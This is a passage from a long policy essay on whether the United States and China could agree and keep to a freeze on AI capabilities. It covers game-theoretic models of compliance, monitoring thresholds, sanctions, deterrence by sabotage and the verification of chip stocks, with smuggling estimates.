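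Chips that China was allowed to use only for running existing models would fit the condition better. Chinese hospitals and factories would benefit, and inspectors could watch for training runs. But if China expelled the inspectors, 100,000 such chips could finish the 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP run in about 35 days. If the chips were in a third country, the United States could cut off China's access to them, and Beijing has learned from the November rule to avoid that dependence.

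Washington could also offer access to its best models, or share the medicines and materials that people develop with them. That would answer the complaint that Wang and Zhang made in June, and sharing medical knowledge would help Chinese patients far more than it would hurt American ones. Tariff cuts are another possibility, and The Straits Times reports that the two governments are already negotiating reductions on $30 billion of goods in each direction. Beijing, in turn, could offer secure supplies of critical minerals in return for a higher ceiling.

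Dodge and Hochberg warn against sharing technology. In 1953 President Eisenhower offered other countries help with peaceful nuclear energy, and some of the material and training ended up in weapons programmes. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied, with heavy water from the United States. Sharing a model that can do research carries a high risk of this kind, much higher than sharing a finished drug.

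The parties could also put an end date on the inequality. Each might stay at its present level for two years and then move to an equal ceiling. Washington would keep its lead for a time, and Beijing would have a written promise of parity. But at the end of the second year, an American president might walk away rather than let China catch up. Washington could reduce that risk by making an early concession, such as lifting part of the November rule on the day of signing.

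An early offer would also be worth more. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's hold on the main inputs to AI, such as chips and the machines that make them, has a half-life of five to ten years. On the shorter estimate, an American offer of chips in late 2031 would have about half the bargaining value of one made now.

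## Would rivals keep to a freeze, and what could answer a breach?

If Washington and Beijing agreed on a ceiling on AI capabilities, no court or police force could enforce it. Each would comply only while it expected to do better by complying than by cheating. That would depend on how dangerous it thought AI was, what it hoped to gain by winning, how likely its rival was to catch it cheating, and how the rival would respond.

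Enemies can have reasons to cooperate. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin defined arms control as cooperation between potential enemies. *The Future of Arms Control*, an article from the same year, argued that military preparations and even war are not zero-sum, so both sides can gain by making war less likely or less damaging.

### Stag hunt or prisoner's dilemma

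The political scientist Robert Jervis begins *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) with Rousseau's stag hunt. The hunters catch the stag only if they all stay at their posts. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, he may catch it, but the others get nothing. Every hunter would rather have a share of the stag, so each will stay as long as he trusts the others to stay. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player's favourite outcome is to cheat while the other cooperates. Jervis also describes Chicken, in which the worst outcome for both players is that neither gives way.

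| Outcome for one country | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 1st choice | 2nd | 2nd |
| It advances while the rival holds back | 2nd | 1st | 1st |
| Both advance | 3rd | 3rd | 4th |
| It holds back while the rival advances | 4th | 4th | 3rd |

In a stag hunt, such as Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, a country should keep to the freeze if it expects its rival to, and advance if it doesn't. In a prisoner's dilemma, it should advance whatever its rival does. In Chicken, a country should give way if it is sure that its rival won't, so each country has a reason to look reckless.

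A British army memorandum of 1903, which Jervis quotes, shows how a planner can reason his way into a race. The writer was considering railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. He listed what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and concluded that building was better on balance, without mentioning the possibility that neither would build.

Jervis thinks fear of being exploited is the main driver of such competition. In the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme thought the United States was far enough ahead to be safe even if the Soviet Union gained a lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe almost certain. Similarly, someone who expects AI to improve gradually can be relaxed about some Chinese cheating, but someone who expects a sudden leap to superintelligence can't. Even a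 trustworthy rival might cheat later, because its current leaders can't bind their successors.

Some recent models of the AI race reach pessimistic conclusions largely because of their assumptions. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma in which a country's security equals its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Under this formula, which has no term for catastrophe, a country that slows down for safety always loses security. The paper justifies the formula on the grounds that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger and loss of control over AI a future one. A government that expected to lose control of AI within a few years would have no reason to accept it.

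*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes catastrophe in its model and finds that it deters nobody. In a nuclear standoff, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*, where *I* is the cost of striking, *π* the chance that the strike succeeds and *D* the damage if it fails. With a cost of 1, a 10% chance of success and damage of 100, the prize would have to exceed 910, or 1,810 if the damage doubled. In the AI race, however, the threshold for going ahead does not depend on *D*, because a country that waits faces the same chance of catastrophe as one that doesn't. That fairly describes a country stopping alone while its rival carries on, but not a treaty under which both stop.

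### What each side stands to gain

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Li Gan, 2026) includes both the risk of catastrophe and the benefit of winning in each country's payoff. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, assigns a value of 1 to surviving and another 4 to gaining strategic control over the rival. If neither country wins outright, they share control equally, which is worth 2 to each. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. A country's payoff is its chance of survival times the total value it would have if it survived, minus the cost of developing AI (0.8) or pausing (0.2).

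| What happens | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| The country advances secretly and its rival doesn't respond | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| The country waits while its rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each country gets more by racing whether the other pauses (3.2 rather than 2.5) or races (1.0 rather than 0.6). Without monitoring, both would race and get 1.0 each, although both would prefer the 2.5 they would each get if both paused.

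Gan assumed all these inputs and says no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control. Small changes in a government's views would change the game. If it put the chance of catastrophe from a single country's breakout at 35% instead of 20%, a secret advance would be worth 2.45, slightly less than a mutual pause, and the game would be a stag hunt. If it kept Gan's risks but valued control at 2.3 instead of 4, the game would be Chicken. If it valued control at less than 2, it would do better to pause whatever its rival did.

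The two governments may also see the stakes differently. If Beijing feared AI enough to be in a stag hunt while Washington was in a prisoner's dilemma, Beijing would expect Washington to cheat and would race too. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins" suggests that he places a high value on control, but it is one politician's slogan and doesn't show how he would weigh a 35% chance of catastrophe if his advisers presented it to him.

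### How much monitoring would deter a cheat

Monitoring can make a pause worthwhile even in a prisoner's dilemma. In Gan's model, the two countries pay for a system that detects a secret advance at random, at an average rate of *m* detections a month, so the chance of detecting nothing during a response window of *w* months is e^(−*mw*). If the system detects the advance within that window, the other country restarts its own programme and the cheat gets the racing payoff of 1.0. Otherwise the cheat gets 3.2.

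Cheating is therefore worth 1.0 plus 2.2 times the chance of escaping discovery, while complying is worth 2.5. A country will comply if its chance of escaping is at most 1.5/2.2, or about 68%. This requires *mw* to be at least the natural logarithm of 2.2/1.5, or 0.383, so the monitoring needed is 0.383 divided by the response window.

With 12 months to catch a cheat, that comes to 0.0319 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average. Such a system would have only about a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time, but this is enough to deter cheating because the cheat would risk losing a gain of 1.5 that it already has in order to gain another 0.7.

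Monitoring also costs money. Gan assumes that each country pays 27 times *m*, the monthly rate of findings. A mutual pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, so neither will pay for more than 1.5/27, or 0.0556, findings a month. At that rate, the window must be at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89, months long to deter cheating. If it is shorter, the monitoring needed costs more than a country gains by pausing instead of racing, and the two countries will race.

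### Why the time to respond runs out

The window depends on how quickly a cheating follower could catch up with a leader that had stopped. Gan takes a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project. The lag is close to Epoch's estimate of seven months for Chinese developers.

Catching up takes longer than the lag because the follower gets much of its progress by copying the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. In his calibration, diffusion closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month and initially provides 81% of the follower's progress. As the gap narrows, the follower has less to copy and has to rely on its own slower research.

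During the pause, however, both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. The follower's own research could therefore go twice as fast after one year as at the start, and four times as fast after two. A secret programme launched after two years would begin from the same frozen model but would need only 5.74 months to catch up. That is still more than a quarter of the original time, because extra chips don't speed up diffusion.

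| Months into the pause | Catch-up time in months | Findings needed per month | Payoff from pausing, after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.638 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.299 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.044 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.699 |

If the leader can restart immediately, the response window equals the catch-up time. That window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9, and from then on each country would get less from a monitored pause than the 1.0 it would get from racing, even if neither has cheated and the visible gap between their models hasn't changed.

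That would be about a year and a half into the five-year pause in Plan A. The comparison is loose, because Gan's pause begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and Plan A's begins when AI reaches the level of top human experts. Even so, a five-year treaty would need a way to keep the window open.

### What moves the date

Halving the cost of monitoring would keep the pause worthwhile until month 31.8. Gan's example assumes a 36-month pause, so after month 31.8 the scheduled restart would come before a cheating rival could catch up. Doubling the cost would rule out an agreement from the first day. A slow response would also shorten the pause. If the leader needed one month to restart, the pause would stop being worthwhile at month 14.8 instead of month 18.9. If it needed two months, that would happen at month 10.9.

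Shared safety research would also help, by making a pause safer. Suppose the treaty required the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors checked that it did. Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause gives a 32% cut in the chance of catastrophe, which would lower the assumed 10% to 6.8%. Pausing would then be worth 2.6 instead of 2.5, so cheating would be less tempting and both countries would pay for more monitoring. The critical window would fall to 5.44 months and the pause would last until month 25.5. The cost of checking the research would offset some of this gain, unless the inspectors monitoring the pause could also check the research.

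The growth of compute matters as much as the cost of monitoring. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, the pause would last only until month 10.9. If compute stopped growing when the pause began, the catch-up time in Gan's equations would stay at about 15 months throughout the pause, provided that better algorithms didn't make up for the lack of new chips. This is a good argument for capping chip production during a pause, as the MIRI draft would allow.

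A follower with more compute is harder to deter. If it had as much compute as the leader but was six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months. The pause would then need about 2.7 times as much monitoring at the start. It could not begin at the cost Gan assumes, but it could at half that cost.

American chip controls have mixed effects on the prospects for a freeze. They slow China's research, and in Gan's model a 25% cut in the follower's speed lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5. But they may convince both governments that the United States would win a race. If the leader expects a race to give it 55% of the control instead of half, the follower gains less from a treaty, and the pause lasts only until month 10.8. At 60%, it lasts until month 2.9. Gan calculates the two effects separately, so the model doesn't show whether the November rule would help or hurt the prospects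 for a freeze.

The leader may cheat as well. Gan's main example assumes the follower always has 12 months to answer an American breakout, which favours the agreement. If that window also shrank as chips accumulated, the date would move to month 12.4.

### Deterrence without much protection

Gan's minimum level of monitoring is enough to make a calculating government indifferent between complying and cheating. At that level, a breakout would still succeed about 68% of the time, so the treaty probably wouldn't protect a country from a reckless rival that cheats anyway.

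Better protection would impose a far greater burden than the countries in Gan's model would accept. To keep the chance of a successful breakout to 10% with a 12-month window, they would need 0.192 findings a month. Under Gan's assumptions, the burden on each country would be about 5.2, more than three times its gain from the pause. Even with the greatest burden they would accept, a breakout at the start would succeed about half the time. So the result is useful only to a government that trusts its rival to calculate roughly as Gan describes.

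Gan also assumes that a country loses its position once its rival's model overtakes its own frozen one. In the same simulation, if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader keeps to the freeze for all 36 months, the leader still reaches the most advanced level first, in month 39.6. A breakout is decisive only if the cheating country can use its temporary lead, for example to attack or coerce its rival, before the leader overtakes it again.

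The model leaves out several things that negotiators would worry about. Every finding in it is true and public, so there are no false alarms or disputes over secret intelligence. Monitoring uses resources but never reveals anything that makes a country less secure, though Coe and Vaynman consider this risk a main reason why arms control is rare. A country that starts cheating cannot change its mind and stop. Gan also examines one decision at a time, without the repeated renewals that might make cooperation easier by giving each side a future relationship to lose. Even when a pause can work, both sides will race if each expects the other to.

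The month figures are therefore best read as showing that a pause can become harder to sustain while everyone obeys it, and this mechanism is more believable than the date.

### Would the injured country respond?

Monitoring won't deter cheating if the country that discovers a breach would do nothing about it. In Gan's example, the leader would restart, because racing is worth 1.0 to it and waiting 0.6. Restarting would give it back a share of control, but would cost more and add to the risk of catastrophe. If the leader thought a race had more than about a 53% chance of ending in catastrophe, it would do better to wait, and a rival that worked this out could cheat without setting off a race.

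That is uncomfortable for people who think AI is extremely dangerous. In the scenario Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, the chance of catastrophe is 75% with unrestrained development and 80% with a race between two countries. Using those risks in the game, Gan finds that the leader's threat to restart isn't credible for the first 6.1 months, until safety research has made a race less deadly. The agreement then works only until month 10.4.

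Assuming a lower danger creates the opposite problem. If unrestrained development has a 25% chance of catastrophe, the threat is credible immediately, but the countries gain so little from pausing that the agreement is worth its monitoring costs only until month 0.1. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement lasts until month 5.3.

During the Cold War, the strategist Fred Iklé argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection will not deter a government unless it fears consequences that outweigh its gains. He considered several possible responses to a violation, including world opinion, the injured country's political reaction, military measures that restore the situation as it would have been without a treaty, and measures that go further. His 1961 article "After Detection—What?" addressed the same problem.

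Resuming development is a restorative measure: it leaves the cheat no worse off than if nobody had signed anything, so the cheat may think it has little to lose. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) reports that Iklé summed up the cheat's reasoning as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Iklé therefore wanted governments to show that they would make a "double sacrifice", accepting both a heavier defence burden and a more dangerous arms competition to leave the violator worse off.

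Suppose a country caught cheating in time ended up with 0 instead of 1.0 because its rival imposed sanctions as well as restarting. Using Gan's figures, a 22% chance of discovery would then be enough to deter cheating, compared with 32% without sanctions. The critical window would fall to about 4.4 months, and the agreement could last until about month 30. This assumes sanctions cost the country imposing them nothing, which is unlikely between two of the world's largest economies.

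### Sanctions

Iklé expected sanctions to work better against cautious violators than adventurous ones. He also thought an injured country might hesitate to answer a past violation if doing so would jeopardise policies it considered more important. He expected little help from world opinion because people soon forget violations.

Roberts is somewhat more hopeful. By 2001, governments had learned to aim sanctions at particular companies and to act together more often. Robert Gallucci, who negotiated with North Korea for the United States in the 1990s, said sanctions were instrumental in getting the decisions Washington wanted from Pyongyang. But Roberts notes that countries do little about cheating that doesn't threaten them. Middle Eastern governments showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian governments showed little interest in Iraq's.

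Other governments may also doubt the evidence of a breach. The Reagan administration failed to convince many allies of its "Yellow Rain" charge that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons. The Clinton administration bombed a Sudanese pharmaceutical factory that it said was making weapons, but critics remained unconvinced. If American intelligence found a secret training run in China, Washington would have to convince governments that remembered such cases, perhaps without revealing how it knew.

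Sanctions on AI have two further weaknesses. They may be too slow, because an embargo might take longer than a six-month window to hurt a laboratory that already has its chips. The United States has also already imposed many of the obvious sanctions. It applied chip controls on 16 November, when there was no treaty to breach, so it can hardly deter a breach by threatening them. If it lifted the controls as part of an agreement, it could threaten to restore them, and China could make a similar threat with critical minerals.

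### Sabotage as a substitute for a treaty

A government could instead try to sabotage the secret project. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang argued that rivals would threaten to sabotage any state's attempt to build superintelligence, because that state might come to dominate them or lose control of the system. Each side would then hold back for fear of sabotage. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

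Sabotage could escalate in steps. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists cyberattacks on training runs, covert damage to cables and power connections, assassinations of researchers, missile strikes on data centres and even nuclear strikes. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, governments would need to set clear procedures for each step, be more open about AI infrastructure and place data centres away from cities to stop a crisis from escalating by accident.

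*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, emphasises that sabotage would prevent a rival from finishing its project, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack. A threat of sabotage could therefore be credible when a threat to restart development is not, because a government that considers a race too dangerous to join might still be willing to disable its rival's data centre.

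States have sabotaged rivals' weapons programmes before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's, and American cyber operations against North Korea's. North Korea has nuclear weapons anyway, and neither Iran nor wartime Germany could retaliate with a nuclear strike. The United States and China both could, so these cases only modestly support the idea that either would attack the other's data centres.

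Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, question whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. They argue that a state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or its rival destroys the project, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage would still be useful, because the racing state would have to spend heavily on protection and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. Their reply supports only slowing the rival down, whereas the original claim was that the threat would hold it back. A better answer is that a state may get its rival's restraint in return for stopping voluntarily, but may get nothing if it loses its data centres in an attack.

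*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, criticises the comparison with nuclear deterrence. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the two also doubt that one country could gain a decisive lead when the United States and China are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a country whose AI systems did all its AI research could turn a small lead into an enormous one. They point out that most frontier companies are planning for such automation. Those plans don't show that the companies will succeed, but a rival government may not want to wait to find out.

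Another disagreement is about how quickly fully automated research could produce superintelligence. David Abecassis, who helped write the MIRI draft, argues that it might take days or weeks, too little time for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years. If Abecassis is right, a treaty that relied on catching a breach at that stage would fail too. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, an earlier proposal to bomb rogue data centres depends on there being a stage of progress that outsiders can observe and interrupt early enough to prevent smarter-than-human AI.

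Critics also say that nobody has drawn a clear line that would trigger an attack. A state might add a little more compute every month without ever giving its rival an obvious moment to act. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully autonomous AI research as the line, and they argue that deterrence can tolerate some vagueness. For example, no rival has shut down the American power grid, although Washington has never specified which cyberattacks it would answer with force. But a grid failure is easy to detect, while a government may not know whether its rival's laboratory has automated 80% of its research or all of it. It could mistakenly attack a project that posed no immediate threat.

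Deterrence by sabotage may weaken over time too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, accept that it would slow both sides down but warn that if AI projects became resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, states could threaten only missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Delaney suggests that people who favour MAIM should not want the highest level of cybersecurity, since it would hide projects from rivals and protect them from milder attacks. But weaker security would also help criminals and terrorists steal the models.

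Delaney breaks the forecast into three parts, starting with a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months. If both happened, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three would happen. These are one researcher's judgements, and even the successful outcome might be a delay of only six months. Delaney argues that whether the delay lasted for years would depend on verification, because without it each side would feel pressure to break out first.

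Hendrycks and Khoja say that the simplest version of their scheme needs no treaty, but that the more stable versions include verification and enforcement, and that the threat of sabotage would give states a reason to negotiate these. The MIRI draft similarly combines the two, but starts with inspectors and keeps force as a last resort. Sabotage is more plausible as a way to enforce a treaty than as a replacement for one. Without inspectors, each government would have to decide whether to attack based on its own spies' guesses, with no agreed way to find out if they were wrong.

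### Evidence that would settle the question

Jervis recommends dividing a large bargain into small ones, so that each side can see whether the other has kept its word before it risks more. The incident channel agreed in September could be the first test. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese network and Washington reported it before Beijing noticed, Beijing would have some evidence that Washington is honest. The two governments could then exchange counts of their AI chips, and Washington could compare China's figures with export records.

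Success in small tests would be encouraging but limited evidence that rivals would keep to a freeze. Because a country gains little by cheating on a chip count and might gain far more from a breakout, a government planning a breakout would have good reason to behave well beforehand. Harder tests would require a government to give up things that a future cheat would especially want, for example by capping its chip production or letting the rival's inspectors choose which building to visit on a day's notice. A refusal would be harder to interpret, because an honest government might also want to protect its military secrets.

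Researchers could also learn more about the beliefs that determine which game the two countries are in. They could ask serving and retired officials from both countries how likely a secret project would be to escape its makers' control, and how much a six-month lead would be worth. Crisis exercises could show whether officials who discover a simulated breach restart, impose sanctions, attack, or argue about the evidence until it is too late to respond. Officials may behave differently in a real crisis, but exercises would at least expose plans that nobody is prepared to carry out.

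Gan's catch-up time is easier to measure. Whenever American companies hold back a strong model for several months, outsiders can see whether Chinese developers close the gap, and how much more slowly they improve without new releases to copy. An agreement could tolerate weak monitoring and slow responses if catching up took a long time, but the threat to restart could sustain hardly any agreement if it took two or three months.

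Each government could also use Iklé's question to test itself. Before signing, a country that meant to enforce a freeze would arrange to keep a research team and a data centre ready to restart within weeks, agree on sanctions with its allies, and decide who could order an attack. If it did none of this, its rival would have good reason to think that cheating would go unpunished.

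## Could secret violations be detected?

In Gan's model, monitoring reveals only cheating. Real inspectors see more than that, and a government that lets them in has to consider what else they will report home.

### Why an honest country might refuse inspectors

Two states that arm against each other spend heavily to reach an outcome they could have negotiated. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that they seldom negotiate it because giving a rival enough access to check for cheating also shows the rival where the state is weak. Fear of cheating, the usual explanation, is incomplete because a state could remove that fear by granting such access. But according to the paper, sometimes any inspection thorough enough to expose cheating would give the rival too great a military advantage.

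In the model, one state can try to arm secretly while the other tries to catch it. An attempt to arm succeeds in any one period with probability *λ*. If it fails, the other side detects it with probability *τ*. A successful attempt is always detected, because the model assumes that nobody can hide the new weapons once they exist. The cheating state therefore loses the rewards of the agreement with probability *λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*).

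Suppose those rewards are worth 20 points, and secret arming subtracts 1 point, has a 10% chance of success and adds 80 points if it succeeds. If we ignore the model's discount for later gains, the expected gain from cheating is 0.1 × 80 − 1, or 7 points, and the expected loss of rewards is 20 × (0.1 + 0.9*τ*) points. The agreement holds if *τ* is at least 28%. If spies and satellites would detect 15% of attempts and inspectors would raise that to 40%, the agreement needs inspectors. But if the inspectors also learn which buildings to bomb, their government may gain more from attacking than from keeping the agreement, and a state that foresees this will not let them in.

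Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three periods that together account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it thought the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Iraq had no weapons programme to hide, but the inspections never convinced the world of that, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it could not otherwise be sure that Germany remained militarily weaker. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor from outside the other's territory.

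The same fear is reasonable with AI. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes an attack on a leading American technology company's data centre in which intruders stole intellectual property. In another case, attackers targeted a single component whose failure would have shut down the whole facility for months. An inspector who learned which component that was could give valuable information to a government considering sabotage.

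However, the trade-off is not fixed. A device that showed foreign inspectors only whether a data centre had kept the rules would satisfy both sides, and much of the technical research on AI verification is aimed at building one.

### Where AI falls among technologies

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) assess 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves and ask which make the trade-off worst. They consider how easily an outsider can distinguish each technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how many other activities depend on it. The second factor matters because inspectors who examine something with many uses will see more than the agreement concerns.

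| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: few obstacles to a deal | Warships and aircraft: states relied on their own intelligence or on restricted inspections |
| Military use hard to distinguish | Production of nuclear fuel: intrusive inspections that states could tolerate | Drones, cyber weapons and, from the 1970s, satellites: the "dead zone" |

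West Germany's attitude in 1967 shows why countries could tolerate nuclear inspections. Its officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets about nuclear technology, but they saw no danger to the rest of the country's defences. They also wanted the Soviets to see for themselves that West Germany was not building a bomb.

Talks on anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s went worse. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, so Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for limits on the American Space Shuttle. The Americans refused, but struggled to devise a way for the Soviets to confirm that the shuttle was harmless. By the 1980s, satellites served so many military and commercial purposes that the Reagan administration thought close inspection would reveal too much.

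Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone because a military AI system may look like a civilian one unless inspectors can examine its inner workings. Governments will refuse that access, since similar systems will be spread throughout their armed forces and economies. Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting behaviour whose effects others can observe, but acknowledge that nobody could then respond until the damage had occurred.

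Their verdict fits an agreement on military AI better than it fits a ceiling on compute. A ceiling forbids any training run above a certain size, whatever its purpose, so inspectors don't have to work out whether a model is for a hospital or an army. They do have to distinguish training a model from running one, which is still difficult because the same chips can do both. The secrecy problem also remains, since one data centre may hold a company's best algorithms, its customers' data and government work.

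An Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), makes a similar distinction. It concludes that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, but that detailed rules on mobile devices such as weapons would face severe political obstacles. The data-centre scheme it describes needs two things that governments can't buy ready-made: specialised monitoring hardware, and a separate data centre, verified by both sides, to analyse the evidence without exposing secrets.

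### Four ways to cheat

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper based partly on 18 expert interviews, divides the inspectors' job into four tasks. They must confirm that declared models and their outputs were produced as the owner claims, that those models have the properties the agreement requires, that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that nobody has a hidden data centre.

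A violator will cheat in whatever way inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors would catch 90% of violations in declared data centres but only 30% of those in hidden ones, a well-informed violator faces a 30% risk of being caught, and adding meters to the declared buildings won't change that.

Using several methods for the same task improves detection, provided they fail for different reasons. Three independent methods that each catch 40% of hidden data centres would together catch 78%. If any deception that defeats one method also defeats the other two, the three together catch only 40%.

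### Chip production and sales

An inspector would probably begin with the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), an earlier MIRI report, recommends tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret data centres. Few companies make advanced chips. Developers are also getting better at spreading a training run over many sites, so there may be no single large building to find.

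Records from chip factories and sellers would reveal missing shipments, or a buyer with more chips than it has declared. They would not cover chips that left the factory before the counting began, or any production that a government conceals. Concealed production matters because China has its own advanced chipmaker, SMIC. American inspectors would therefore need access to SMIC's factories as well as to sales records from companies outside China.

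Companies already keep the basic records, but governments have not combined them into a register that two rivals could trust. The MIRI draft allows 120 days to find and consolidate the existing chips. That looks optimistic given what Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found about chips the United States has tried to keep out of China since 2022.

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure would be about 3% of the world's AI computing power and roughly a third of China's. Indictments and press investigations account for almost 300,000 of these chips, though courts have not yet tested most of the allegations and some of the chips may never have reached China.

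The rest of the estimate depends on assumptions. Epoch AI calculated the total in two ways and blended the results. It scaled up the known cases to allow for undetected smuggling, which gave a middle figure of 530,000. It also multiplied the estimated number of Chinese dealers by their estimated sales and adjusted for buyers who don't use dealers, which gave 700,000.

For the first calculation, Epoch AI assumed that investigators had detected between 10% and 80% of the smuggled chips, with a middle value of about 25%. (A footnote gives the upper end as 60%.) Epoch AI took that middle value partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. The figure is a reasonable guess, but nobody has measured how often investigators catch chip smugglers.

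Two earlier estimates broadly agree with Epoch AI's. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at 140,000, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000, and a ChinaTalk analyst put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI modelled its calculation of dealers' sales on CNAS's.

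Smuggling under export controls is only a rough guide to cheating under a treaty. Selling the banned chips is legal inside China, so dealers advertise and reporters can call them, whereas a government running a secret project would try to hide it. But a government that had signed a treaty would have promised to help with the search, and inspectors could demand to see warehouses. The clearest lesson is that the starting count could be a third below the true total if Beijing declared only the chips it had acquired legally.

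Future chips could report roughly where they are without anyone entering the building. A chip would answer signals from servers in known places, and the delay would limit how far away it could be. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within a thousandth of a second must come from less than 150 kilometres away. But each chip would prove its identity with a secret digital key, and someone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. Scher and Thiergart therefore think chips would first need better protection against tampering.

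### If one chip in a hundred is missing

Suppose a country declares two million H100-equivalent chips, close to what Epoch AI's figures imply for China at the end of 2025. Inspectors confirm these but suspect that the country also has undeclared chips, equal to a small share of the declared stock. At the speed assumed earlier, 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, the undeclared chips could do the following.

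| Missing share | Chips | Time to reach the MIRI limit of 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to finish a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,000 | 2 weeks | 4.8 years |
| 1% | 20,000 | 35 hours | 174 days |
| 3% | 60,000 | 12 hours | 58 days |

No realistic chip count could rule out a secret run just above the MIRI limit. That may not matter much, because the resulting model would still be trained with far less compute than existing models. The larger run is more worrying because, with 1% of the chips missing, a cheat would finish it in under six months, well within the 12 months that Gan's follower initially needs to catch up. A run four times larger, about the size of the biggest known runs of 2025, would take almost two years.

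These times assume that the cheat can gather the chips in one place, connect them well and keep them all working. Chips scattered among many owners would be much slower to use, and might not be usable together at all. The 660,000 smuggled chips in Epoch AI's figure therefore do not by themselves amount to a secret project, although a government that collected them all could finish the 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP run in about five days.

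The accuracy an agreement needs depends on what it is meant to prevent. An error of 0.1% might be acceptable if only very large training runs are dangerous, but it would be much too high if better algorithms made a small run dangerous.

### Satellites and electricity

Governments and private researchers already use satellites to find large data centres. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends using satellite images alongside other methods, partly because companies don't publish enough about their data centres. Baker and colleagues also treat satellites as a supplement to their main checks.

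Satellite images are least useful for clusters of the sizes in the table. At 700 watts each, 20,000 H100s would draw 14 megawatts before cooling and other equipment, about as much as an ordinary factory might. The images would not show whether a building of that size contained AI chips. Electricity records would narrow the search, but the government under suspicion might control them.

Documents can reveal more than pictures. Bloomberg found plans to use more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in 39 data centres in the Chinese regions of Xinjiang and Qinghai, according to The Decoder. People familiar with American government investigations told Bloomberg they had not heard of the Xinjiang projects and doubted that any smuggling network could supply over 100,000 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. Epoch AI later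 estimated that smugglers had supplied several times that number to China as a whole by the end of 2025. The reporters found projects that officials had missed, but the builders had made little effort to hide them.

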